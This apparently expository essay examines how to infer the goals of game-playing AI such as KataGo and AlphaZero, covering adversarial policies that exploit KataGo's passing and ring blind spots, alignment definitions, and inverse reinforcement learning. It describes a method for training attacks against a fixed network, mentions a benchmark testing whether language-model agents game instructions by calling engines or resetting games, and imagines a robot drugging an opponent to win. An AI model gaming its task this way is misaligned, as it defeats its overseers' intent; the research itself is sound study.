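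The test is slightly weaker than the minimax standard, since a player could avoid every mistake of this kind and still shuffle its pieces forever without delivering checkmate. The program is also limited to 400 simulations, which is a small number, but deeper search does not remove the problem in harder positions. Haque's master's thesis extended the study to five-piece endings, and *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some of these are far too hard for the strongest available network even with deep search. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela missed a forced checkmate in a composed puzzle after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed one wrong move and 7.4% followed the check that starts the mate, whose benefit appears only at the end of a long line containing a sacrifice.

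The weak network was still a beginner, but when it could search it kept the right result in more than 99% of positions, presumably because checkmate was often within reach. This figure may overstate its skill, because in many endings most legal moves preserve the result, and Haque and colleagues do not report how a random player would have scored.

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgame problems in which walls of safe stones divide the board into small, separate fights, so that an exact solver can work out each fight and combine the answers. On 22 published problems in which White has to find the way to win by half a point, KataGo with a strong network and 100 simulations found a winning move in 74% on average. It also played games against the solver from 126 easier positions derived from such problems, and kept the win in 90.8% of the games. More search did not always help. In one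 problem with a single winning move, KataGo put almost all its simulations after the 25,600th into a losing move.

The same experiments show that whether a move is a mistake depends on the player's goal. The solver also marks the moves that improve the position most by a measure from the mathematics of combined games. These moves always win, but other moves may win too. On 125 of the easier positions, KataGo chose a winning move 97.6% of the time and one of the most valuable moves only 85% of the time. Most of its moves that were not among the most valuable still won, so they were not errors for a player whose goal is just to win. Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo seems to concentrate on finding any win.

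### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Endgame tests measure how often a program errs on a fixed list of positions, but not how much an opponent could gain by steering the game towards positions where the program errs. The usual measure of this is *exploitability*, the amount by which a best response to the program beats the value of the game. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, but any opponent that does well against the program provides a lower bound on it.

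In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to train such an opponent for KataGo. They kept a KataGo network fixed and trained a second program, the *adversary*, by having it play against that network. The method was close to AlphaZero's, with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. To predict KataGo's replies, its search used KataGo's network instead of its own. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

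The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. It secured one small corner and scattered stones that could not survive across the rest of the board. KataGo then passed as though the game were over. The adversary passed too, and under the Tromp–Taylor rules KataGo got no points for the areas where enemy stones remained. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

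So they trained a second adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to form a large group in a ring and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unprotected KataGo with 4,096 simulations a move, which they estimated was already much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million simulations a move, and 72% of 50 against KataGo with ten million, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware.

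When players alternate colours, the value of the game averages 0, because one colour is worth +1 and the other −1. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo is an expected return of 2 × 0.973 − 1, or about 0.95, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least about 0.95. A perfect player's would be 0, and the maximum is 1. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and others beat a private copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when it played without search and in 65% when it used 800 simulations a move, so its exploitability at 800 simulations is at least 0.3.

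Yet the ring-capturing adversary loses to human amateurs, so although it is close to a best response to KataGo, it is far from minimax-optimal. Nor can players be ranked in a single order from worse to better at Go, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. People can also learn the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help.

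KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and within months the original adversary hardly ever won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a *vision transformer*, which does not process the board through small local patches, in case the old design caused the weakness. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program.

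| Defence | Simulations a move for the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence (another adversary) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attacks in the table capture a ring, with variations that Tseng and colleagues describe as subtle to a human and no harder to defend against. A sixth adversary used a different method, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. It induced the network to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the ban on repetition then stopped the network from recapturing. The defences did make attacks harder, and the 81% adversary won only 4% of games when its opponent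 had 4,096 simulations, but none of them made KataGo as hard to fool as a person. With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as the likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

These networks date from May 2024 at the latest, and KataGo has kept training since, so the win rates may not hold for the current version. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone start, from which White probably loses against perfect play. Even an optimal player could have lost to him, so his win does not show that KataGo plays suboptimally.

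### A different goal or a mistake about the board

KataGo's forecasts make it unlikely that its goal was something other than winning, such as building large rings, with winning as a side effect that this opponent prevented. The final results alone can't rule this out, but Wang and colleagues also recorded the probability of winning that KataGo computed on each turn. This was typically above 99% for most of the game, then dropped suddenly to near-certain defeat, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. If KataGo had been giving up the win for something else, it should have been forecasting a loss when it played the fatal moves, but it was forecasting a win.

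The effect of search supports the same conclusion and can be measured without access to the forecasts. KataGo lost fewer of these games when it searched more, which one would not expect if losing them achieved its goal. Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. A few components of the network responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions changed those components in much the same way as breaking the ring. This is consistent with a defect in how KataGo assesses rings.

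The passing attack is less clear-cut. Human players would have agreed to remove the adversary's hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would then have won. Its passes are therefore consistent with the goal of winning under the scoring people use, but also with the goal of winning under Tromp–Taylor if it misjudged the count. The second explanation is better supported. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo was both trained and configured to use Tromp–Taylor, and the attack targeted a version without search, which could not check what a second pass would lead to.

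The explanation that the system wanted to win but misjudged the board can be checked in this case, because its forecasts were recorded and the error follows one recognisable pattern across thousands of games. The explanation would be empty if an observer could invent a misjudgement for every loss.

### The agent without its mistakes

Alignment researchers use the distinction to separate harm an AI system does by pursuing a bad goal from harm it does by pursuing a good goal badly. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that introduced behavioural objectives, proposed three definitions. An agent is *impact aligned* if it does not take actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is *intent aligned* if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned. It is *capability robust* if it performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations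 unlike those it was trained in. Hubinger claims that an agent that is both intent aligned and capability robust will be impact aligned.

An optimal policy describes how the agent would behave if it never made mistakes. KataGo's behavioural objective is to win, and the optimal policy for that objective plays perfect Go, which harms nobody. The captured rings therefore count as failures of capability robustness, not of intent alignment. This seems right, given the forecasts.

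It is less obvious how good an agent's performance has to be. One reviewer of the definitions imagined an AI researcher who means well and unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The optimal policy for this person's goals would not build it, so they are intent aligned. But their actions are catastrophic, so by Hubinger's claim they must lack capability robustness, and the reviewer could not see in what sense they do. One can answer that they did badly by their own standards in a new situation. But then "performs well" has to exclude every catastrophic mistake, and it becomes almost true by definition that the two properties together prevent catastrophe. The reviewer also pointed out that no agent can do well in every possible new situation, so the definition needs some limit on which situations count. (Other researchers doubt that capability robustness can stand as a separate property at all,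 since an agent that does badly at one objective may be doing well at another that fits its past behaviour equally well.)

Another commenter asked what it means for an objective itself to be aligned, and gave the example of a robot trying to beat the commenter at chess. A weak robot concentrates on finding good moves and is harmless. A stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. The example raises the question of whether the robot's alignment has changed or the weak robot was misaligned all along.

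By Hubinger's definition, the weak robot was never intent aligned if its objective is to beat the commenter by any available means. It may be impact aligned while it stays weak, but the optimal policy for that objective includes drugging the commenter's tea whenever this raises the chance of winning. Getting better at chess doesn't remove this incentive. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that chess is a draw with perfect play. If that is correct, the robot can't force a win against a perfect opponent through legal moves alone, however strong it becomes, but it may be able to by drugging the opponent.

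Defining alignment by the optimal policy has the advantage of revealing the danger before the robot is capable enough to act on it. But whether a system counts as aligned then depends on both the actions available to it and its exact objective. AlphaZero can only place a stone or pass, so its optimal policy for "win at Go" is harmless. The optimal policy for the same objective may be harmful in a system with hands. As for the exact objective, "beat this person" and "beat this person by good chess" predict the same moves from a robot too weak to think of the tea, so we cannot tell from its games whether it is intent aligned.

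*CheatBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents game their instructions. One of its tasks is to win a chess or Go game from a favourable position against a strong engine (KataGo for Go). Besides making moves, the agent can reset the game up to six times, open files and send requests to other software, and the instructions do not explicitly forbid help from an engine. With these options, the optimal policy for winning the game need not involve skill at Go.

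## Inferring a goal from play that contains mistakes

KataGo lost nearly all its games against the ring-capturing adversary, although its forecasts suggest that it was trying to win them. An observer who saw only the moves would have to separate KataGo's goal from its mistakes in pursuing it. The definition of a behavioural objective relies on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to do this.

Researchers also have practical reasons for wanting IRL. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that a reward function can be hard to write by hand, even for a simple task like inserting a peg, when the robot's input is camera pixels. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) proposes using IRL to learn a skill from an expert and to find out which reward function a natural system is optimising.

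### Reward functions that make the observed play optimal

Ng and Russell assume that the observed behaviour is optimal and look for the reward functions that would make it so. Suppose there are finitely many states, and being in state s pays R(s). Let P(s′|s,a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and let μ be the observed policy. The expected return from following μ, starting in s, is

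V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, μ(s)) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. The policy μ is optimal for R if, for every state s and every other action a,

Σ P(s′|s, μ(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

In words, the action that μ takes must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action leads to. R(s) drops out of the comparison because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the rule that an optimal policy takes a highest-valued action in every state. Writing the transition probabilities as matrices and solving the first equation for V turns the condition into

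(P_μ − P_a)(I − γP_μ)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

where I is the identity matrix. This is a list of linear inequalities in R, which a computer can check or solve quickly.

A robot can move to either of two squares, left or right, at each step. It always goes to the right square and stays there. Being on the right square forever is worth R(right)/(1 − γ). Starting on the left and then moving right is worth R(left) + γR(right)/(1 − γ). The first value is at least as large as the second exactly when R(right) ≥ R(left), so this inequality is all we can infer from the robot's behaviour. Rewards of 1 for right and 0 for left satisfy it, as do 1,000 and −3, or 5 and 5.

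Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition. In any environment, a reward of zero everywhere makes V zero everywhere, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell call the existence of so many fitting reward functions *degeneracy*. They propose choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, this method gives the robot's right square 1 and its left square −1. That choice is sensible, but the robot's behaviour doesn't determine it, since the robot would have behaved identically with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1.

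The assumption of optimality causes more trouble in Go. Suppose an observer treats the ring-capturing adversary as part of KataGo's environment, so that the next state is the position after the adversary's reply. Human amateurs beat this adversary, so a better policy than KataGo's exists, and the win–loss reward fails the condition. The zero reward meets the condition, and so does the reward function that gives 1 for every move KataGo makes. KataGo's mistakes therefore rule out the only informative candidate and leave two that predict nothing.

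### Allowing for mistakes

A player can make mistakes and still choose good moves more often than bad ones. The usual way to model this is to suppose that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s,b))

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return after action a (not the running average in AlphaZero's search), and β is the player's skill level. Researchers call such a player *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that methods built on this idea have mostly replaced those that maximise the margin between the observed policy and other policies.

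Suppose a Go player is choosing among three moves with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With β = 4, the exponentials are e^3.6 = 36.6, e^2.4 = 11.0 and e^0.4 = 1.5. Dividing each by their total, 49.1, gives the probabilities in the third row below.

| β | Move A (wins 0.9) | Move B (wins 0.6) | Move C (wins 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
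| 1 | 45.7% | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 74.5% | 22.4% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A player with β = 0 moves at random, and as β grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best move. Big mistakes are rarer than small ones at any positive β.

With this model, a few bad moves no longer rule out a goal. Suppose an observer is deciding whether a player wants to win or to lose, with β = 4 in both cases. A player who wants to lose would choose A 3.5% of the time, B 11.5% and C 85.0%. In ten choices of this kind, the player chooses A seven times, B twice and C once. Each A is 21.5 times as likely if the player wants to win, and each B about twice as likely. The single C is 28 times as likely if the player wants to lose. Multiplying the ten ratios gives odds of about 290 million to one that the player wants to win, despite the one C, if the observer initially thought both hypotheses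 equally likely.

### Different goals behind the same play

The observer in this example knew β. Usually β is unknown as well, and the observer can then infer less from the player's choices. The logarithm of 74.5/22.4 is 1.2, which is 4 × (0.9 − 0.6), so the observer can calculate the product of β and the difference in value from the frequencies, but not either factor separately.

Doubling all the rewards and halving β therefore changes nothing in the play. For example, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gives the three moves expected returns of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8. The differences between these returns are twice as large as those between the win probabilities, so a player with β = 2 makes exactly the choices in the table's third row. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes, because doubling a reward function doesn't change how it ranks policies. But nobody can tell from the play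 alone whether a player cares a great deal and is clumsy, or cares little and is careful.

Reversing the signs of both the moves' values and β also leaves the player's choices unchanged, and this matters far more. If the player's goal is to lose, the moves are worth −0.9, −0.6 and −0.1. With β at −4, the products β·Q are again 3.6, 2.4 and 0.4, and the player again chooses A 74.5% of the time. This player wants to lose but errs systematically, preferring a move the more it damages their own aim. Their play is indistinguishable from that of a fairly skilled player who wants to win. If the observer considers the two players equally likely before seeing any moves, the odds of 290 million to one drop to even. The odds were so high above because the observer had assumed, without evidence from the moves, that players do better than chance at what they want.

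Even an observer who knows β and its sign cannot recover the reward function completely. Suppose someone pays a Go player 0.01 for each point by which their lead grows, charges 0.01 for each point by which it shrinks, and takes back the net total when the game ends. Let Φ(s) be 0.01 times the lead in position s, and let it be 0 at the start and after the end. Each move from s to s′ earns an extra Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and these payments cancel over a whole game. From any position s in the middle of a game, the remaining payments add up to −Φ(s) whichever move the player chooses. The payments therefore can't affect the player's choice, and an observer cannot tell this player from one who is paid only for winning. With a discount factor γ, the same result holds if the extra payment is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It holds for any function Φ, so one number for each state remains arbitrary.

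The mathematicians Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised all the reward functions that lead to a given policy when the agent also gets a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, which produces exponential choice of the kind above. They also showed that an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant by seeing how an agent with the same reward function behaves under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. For example, the payments for a growing lead cancel only for the discount factor used to calculate them, so a player with another discount factor would start to care about the lead along the way. Similarly, if the organisers could stop a game halfway without taking the money back, the paid player would have a reason to build an early lead and the other would not.

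### When the model of mistakes is wrong

The exponential formula treats each choice as independent, but real players repeat their mistakes. Suppose a player wants to win but misjudges one kind of position and plays B every time it comes up. An observer using β = 4 compares winning with a rival goal that swaps the values of A and B. Each B is then e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely under the rival goal. After ten repetitions, the odds are e^12, or about 160,000, to one against the player's real goal.

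Re-estimating the player's skill doesn't help. A player who wants to win chooses B at most about 34% of the time, whatever the value of β, while a player with the rival goal and a high β chooses it nearly always. More data of the same kind would make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

KataGo made essentially the same misjudgement in thousands of games against the adversary, so an observer who counted each lost ring as an independent slip could conclude that KataGo wanted to lose its rings. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's errors are also systematic, and cite experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues in which repeated suboptimal actions caused errors in an inference that assumed noisy rationality. Evans and colleagues instead built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferred these together with the preferences, a method that works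 only for biases somebody has thought of.

### Any goal, given a suitable planner

The sign reversal is a special case of a much more general result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the *planner* p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases, so it is the most general form of rationality model. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy μ if p(R) = μ. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows μ completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

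Even then, every reward function is compatible with μ. For any R, one can take the planner that ignores its input and always returns μ. This proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, but it shows that the moves put no limit on the goal until somebody limits the planner. For AlphaZero, the following pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Description of AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
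| Ignores the reward and returns μ | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and just plays these moves |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move μ makes, otherwise 0 | It wants to play exactly these moves, and does so perfectly |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move μ makes, otherwise 0 | It wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always fails |
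| Self-play training followed by search | Win–loss | It wants to win and is very good at it |
| The same procedure applied to the negative of the reward it receives | Negative of win–loss | It wants to lose and is very bad at it |

Watching the agent in more environments resolves the ambiguity about rewards for a growing lead, but it doesn't resolve this one, because μ already covers every situation we could observe.

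This would matter to anyone who wanted to help the agent. The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some compatible reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Comparing R with −R shows why. The helper's regret under R is the best return minus its own return, and its regret under −R is its own return minus the worst, with all returns measured by R. These two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is half of that difference or more. If the helper makes the player win half the games, the expected return is 0, and the regret is 1 out of a possible 2 whether the player wanted to win or to lose.

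Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which neither explanation needs a perverse planner. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have gone by the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and have judged from his confidence that he had the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and under each her decision is reasonable given her estimate of Bob's cards.

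We could examine the procedure Alice uses to decide whether to call. If it computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. But we would need to know that what looks like an estimate of her chance of winning really is one. We could also watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would reveal a human Alice's goal in practice, but only because we bring many assumptions to other people's behaviour.

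### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring the simplest pair does not resolve this "anything fits" result, although a preference for simplicity usually resolves results of this type. That preference is a natural response to the table, because several of its descriptions look contrived. Like Campolo, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K.

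The argument has two steps. If a program prints a compatible pair (p, R), a short addition makes it apply p to R and print μ. So, for some small constant c₁,

K(μ) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Conversely, a program that prints μ needs only a short addition to print the planner that always returns μ, together with the zero reward. Writing p_μ for that planner,

K(p_μ, 0) ≤ K(μ) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

This holds for every compatible pair, so the description in which the agent wants nothing is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest one. The same is true of the descriptions in which the agent wants to make exactly the moves it makes, or wants to avoid them. Reversing both signs in (p, R) adds only a few characters, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose.

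The argument also depends on the choice of programming language. A language could be designed to give one favoured pair the code "0" and make everything else enormously long, so the argument requires a language that has short code for operations such as reversing a sign, as ordinary languages do. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the empty pairs still do well under measures that also count running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the empty pairs in the table, but one could get around this by splitting the states into two groups and using a different empty pair on each.

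They go further for human beings and conjecture that the description we would find reasonable is *more* complex than the empty ones. This argument rests on how much detail an account of human bias has to contain, and unlike the earlier one it is not a proof. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to reproduce the size of such effects and also decide which of them are errors. People disagree about that across and within cultures, and sometimes change their own minds.

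The argument from simplicity is stronger for AlphaZero than for a person, because AlphaZero's training code gives a short description of its policy μ (if one fixes the random numbers used in training). There may be no much shorter description of μ, in which case describing AlphaZero as wanting to win is about as simple as describing it as wanting nothing. But describing it as wanting to lose is about as simple too, so simplicity gives an observer no reason to choose the sensible description. Campolo's test of short descriptions can therefore show that a goal helps to compress AlphaZero's play without showing which goal it is.

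We know that AlphaZero's planner was self-play followed by search because DeepMind published how the program was made. An observer could not learn this from any amount of play. Without such information, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People do agree fairly well about what others want and where others go wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation.

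In Go, the modest assumption that players are usually better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the reversed-sign descriptions, in which they want to lose. The effect of search on the ring attack also counts against these descriptions. KataGo loses to the attack less often when it searches longer, so if it wanted to lose, searching longer would make it worse at getting what it wants. Such a planner is mathematically possible, but few observers would accept it as a description of KataGo.

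### What "perfect" would have to mean

A critic of the definition also asked how "perfect IRL" would determine the set of available actions, which affects what counts as a mistake. If KataGo's options are all the legal moves, then the move that loses the ring is a bad choice. If its options are the moves that 4,096 simulations with its network could have identified as best, it may have done as well as it could. The same critic said that calling the definition more formal implied a precision it lacked, and a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* agreed that the wording should not have been there. The reviewer who raised the case of the well-meaning AI researcher also found it far from clear what perfect IRL is.

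This vagueness matters for the claim that a system can have a good objective and still perform badly on it in new situations (a lack of capability robustness). Suppose perfect IRL assumes that behaviour is optimal. It would then recover an objective that the system achieves as well as possible everywhere, so no system could fail at its own behavioural objective. In most cases that objective would just be the policy written in another form. We would have to conclude from KataGo's lost rings that its objective was never to win, and treat every failure of skill as a difference in goals. One alignment researcher said that every such failure seemed open to this interpretation, and asked for a counterexample.

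If perfect IRL corrects for mistakes, the objective it recovers is closer to what the system is trying to do, and the system can fail to achieve it. But this correction requires distinguishing mistakes from unusual preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot do this from behaviour alone.

Adding or removing data does not solve the problem of inferring a goal. Many objectives fit the training games but imply different moves in new positions. If an observer instead knew what the system would do in every possible situation, they would no longer need an objective to predict its behaviour or judge whether it is safe. Some researchers conclude that failures in new situations range from becoming inept to competently pursuing something else, with no exact boundary between the two. They still find it useful to talk about goals for predicting what a system will do.

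It seems better to accept the second version of the definition and state the assumption openly. "KataGo's behavioural objective is to win" then means that KataGo aims to win and that its departures from good play come from limited search and faulty evaluation of positions. Evidence can count against the second part of this claim. If KataGo's errors had grown with more search, or had occurred only where its forecasts were accurate, limited search and faulty evaluation would have been a poor explanation of them. Stating the assumption doesn't refute the impossibility result, because some other pair of planner and goal will always fit. But it lets people examine and criticise the choice of planner, as they can any other modelling assumption.

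### Failed plans as evidence of a goal

People often infer goals from failures. Children of 18 months, for example, offer help to adults whose plans have just gone wrong. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does something similar. It treats mistakes as the result of noise in the agent's planning, whereas the exponential formula places the noise in each separate action.

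The agent in the model searches for a route to its goal, but stops after examining a limited number of states. This limit varies randomly between searches and averages 38 in the main experiments. The search is a noisy form of A*, a standard method that adds the length of the route so far to an estimate of the remaining distance, called a *heuristic*. It usually explores the states with the lowest total. When the agent reaches the limit, it follows its unfinished plan towards the most recently chosen state, which tends to be a promising one. It plans again when it reaches the end of the plan or when something unexpected happens.

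The observer's program keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and the plan made so far. After each observed step, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the step. At intervals it discards unlikely hypotheses and copies likely ones, and it can also bring back a discarded goal or revise a plan from the point where it went wrong. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that contain it.

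One test environment is a maze with three coloured gems, some locked doors, and keys that each work once. In one example the agent wants the blue gem. It needs two more keys from the bottom of the maze, but ignores them and uses its only key on the first door in front of the gem. The agent is now closer to the gem but can never reach it. The planner model assigns the blue gem the highest probability as soon as the agent turns towards that door, and still does after the failure, because a short search would be likely to produce such a plan.

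Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian IRL, which uses the exponential formula. The Bayesian IRL estimate settled on the red gem and did not change. For an agent that wants the blue gem, unlocking the door has a value of 0 because the gem is unreachable afterwards, so under the formula the act can only be a random slip. Once no gem is reachable, every action has the same value under every goal, so further observations don't change the estimate. A third method, which compares the agent's route with the shortest route to each goal, returned to equal probabilities for the three gems because it assumes that agents can always reach their goals.

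The larger tests cover four environments. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the observed steps, across a mix of optimal and imperfect routes.

| Environment (possible goals) | Random guess | Planner model | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL shown the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 33% | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 33% | 74% | 33% | 80% |
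| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 20% | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Cyberattacks on servers (20) | 5% | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did badly in the larger environments mainly because its value calculations had not converged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran it with the calculations concentrated on the states that occur in the test routes, which an observer working in real time could not do. It then ranked the true goal first more often than the planner model did in all four environments. The method based on shortest routes was also more accurate than the planner model at this stage on the imperfect routes, though it needed up to 30 times as much computing per step. The planner model's main advantage in these figures is therefore speed.

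Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the figures provide little evidence about failed plans, because most of the environments do not allow an irreversible failure. The evidence on failure comes from a few hand-picked examples. In a pilot study, people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten routes, six of which were clearly suboptimal or failed. The planner model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. The paper gives the number of people as eight in one place and five in another, and either number is small enough that the result is preliminary.

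Agreement with people is also a limited success, because the assumptions people share could be wrong about a Go program. It does suggest that the model contains some of those assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann hoped somebody would write down.

The method depends on its model of how the agent plans, but less than one might expect. When five people steered the agent, the program ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in the word task, although it had no information about how they planned. It did much worse in the word task with agents that used a crude heuristic, counting only how many parts of the goal were still missing. Its success rate was 43% when its model used a better heuristic than the agents did, and 37% when its model used the same one. So the low scores came mostly from the agents' behaviour, which was nearly random and carried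 little information about any goal.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the planner in advance, apart from a few settings. Their agent always prefers states that seem closer to its goal, which rules out an agent that wants one gem but systematically heads for another. To apply the idea to KataGo, an observer would need a model of a Go player that searches a limited number of positions and misjudges rings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using Monte Carlo tree search as the planner in future work. If that planner also misjudged rings, the observer would expect a program trying to win to lose them. But the observer would have to know about the blind spot, or infer it from other games, before treating the losses as evidence that KataGo's goal is to win.

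The observer also has to supply a complete list of possible goals. The lists in these tests had between 3 and 20 goals and always included the true one. If an agent's only goal in the maze were to open doors, the program would still divide all of its probability among the three gems.

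## Telling apart goals that fit the same games

AlphaZero's goal could be to win at Go, or it could be to win by as many points as possible. In most positions the same move is best for both goals, because capturing stones and surrounding territory usually serve both. To find out which goal a program has, an observer needs positions where the best move for one goal differs from the best move for the other.

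### Winning or increasing the margin

Suppose a program plays White in two games. It is ahead in one and behind in the other, and in each it must choose between a safe move and a risky one.

| Position | Move | Possible results for White | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | Certain win by 2.5 points | 100% | +2.5 |
| Ahead | Risky | 80% win by 20.5, 20% loss by 9.5 | 80% | +14.5 |
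| Behind | Safe | Certain loss by 3.5 points | 0% | −3.5 |
| Behind | Risky | 10% win by 2.5, 90% loss by 31.5 | 10% | −28.1 |

A player who wants to win plays safe when ahead and takes risks when behind, while a player who wants the largest average margin does the opposite in both cases. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, notes that strong players of many strategy games follow the first pattern, favouring simple moves when winning and looking for complications when losing.

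AlphaGo gave away points when it was ahead. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) note in *Leela Zero Score* that AlphaGo and its descendants play endgame moves that don't maximise their score, and attribute this to the reward, which makes all won positions equally good. AlphaGo also gave away points when it was behind. In its fourth game against Lee Sedol, the only one of the five that it lost, its estimated chance of winning fell sharply a few moves after Lee's 78th move, and it then played a series of moves that commentators found bizarre. A player trying to keep the margin small would have avoided these moves, but they had no downside for a player for whom a loss by 30 points is no worse than a loss by one.

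The strange moves are weaker evidence of AlphaGo's goal than the safe ones. Once every move leads to an almost certain loss, the forecasts for different moves differ by tiny amounts that may be mostly error, so the choice becomes nearly arbitrary. A program that had stopped evaluating the position accurately could play in much the same way.

Pasqualini and colleagues trained a program to pursue the winning margin instead. They started from Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, and trained it on a 9 × 9 board. They changed the network to predict the final score difference rather than the winner, and the search favoured moves with a high predicted score. Go programmers commonly believed this would not work, partly because a single point can change the winner, but nobody had published evidence either way.

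The program learned to play, but it stopped improving early. It won 48% of its games against a win-trained program rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. It lost 14–1 to a strong amateur, one of the paper's authors, despite having a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its lead when it could have accepted a narrow win, and it took such bad risks that it lost.

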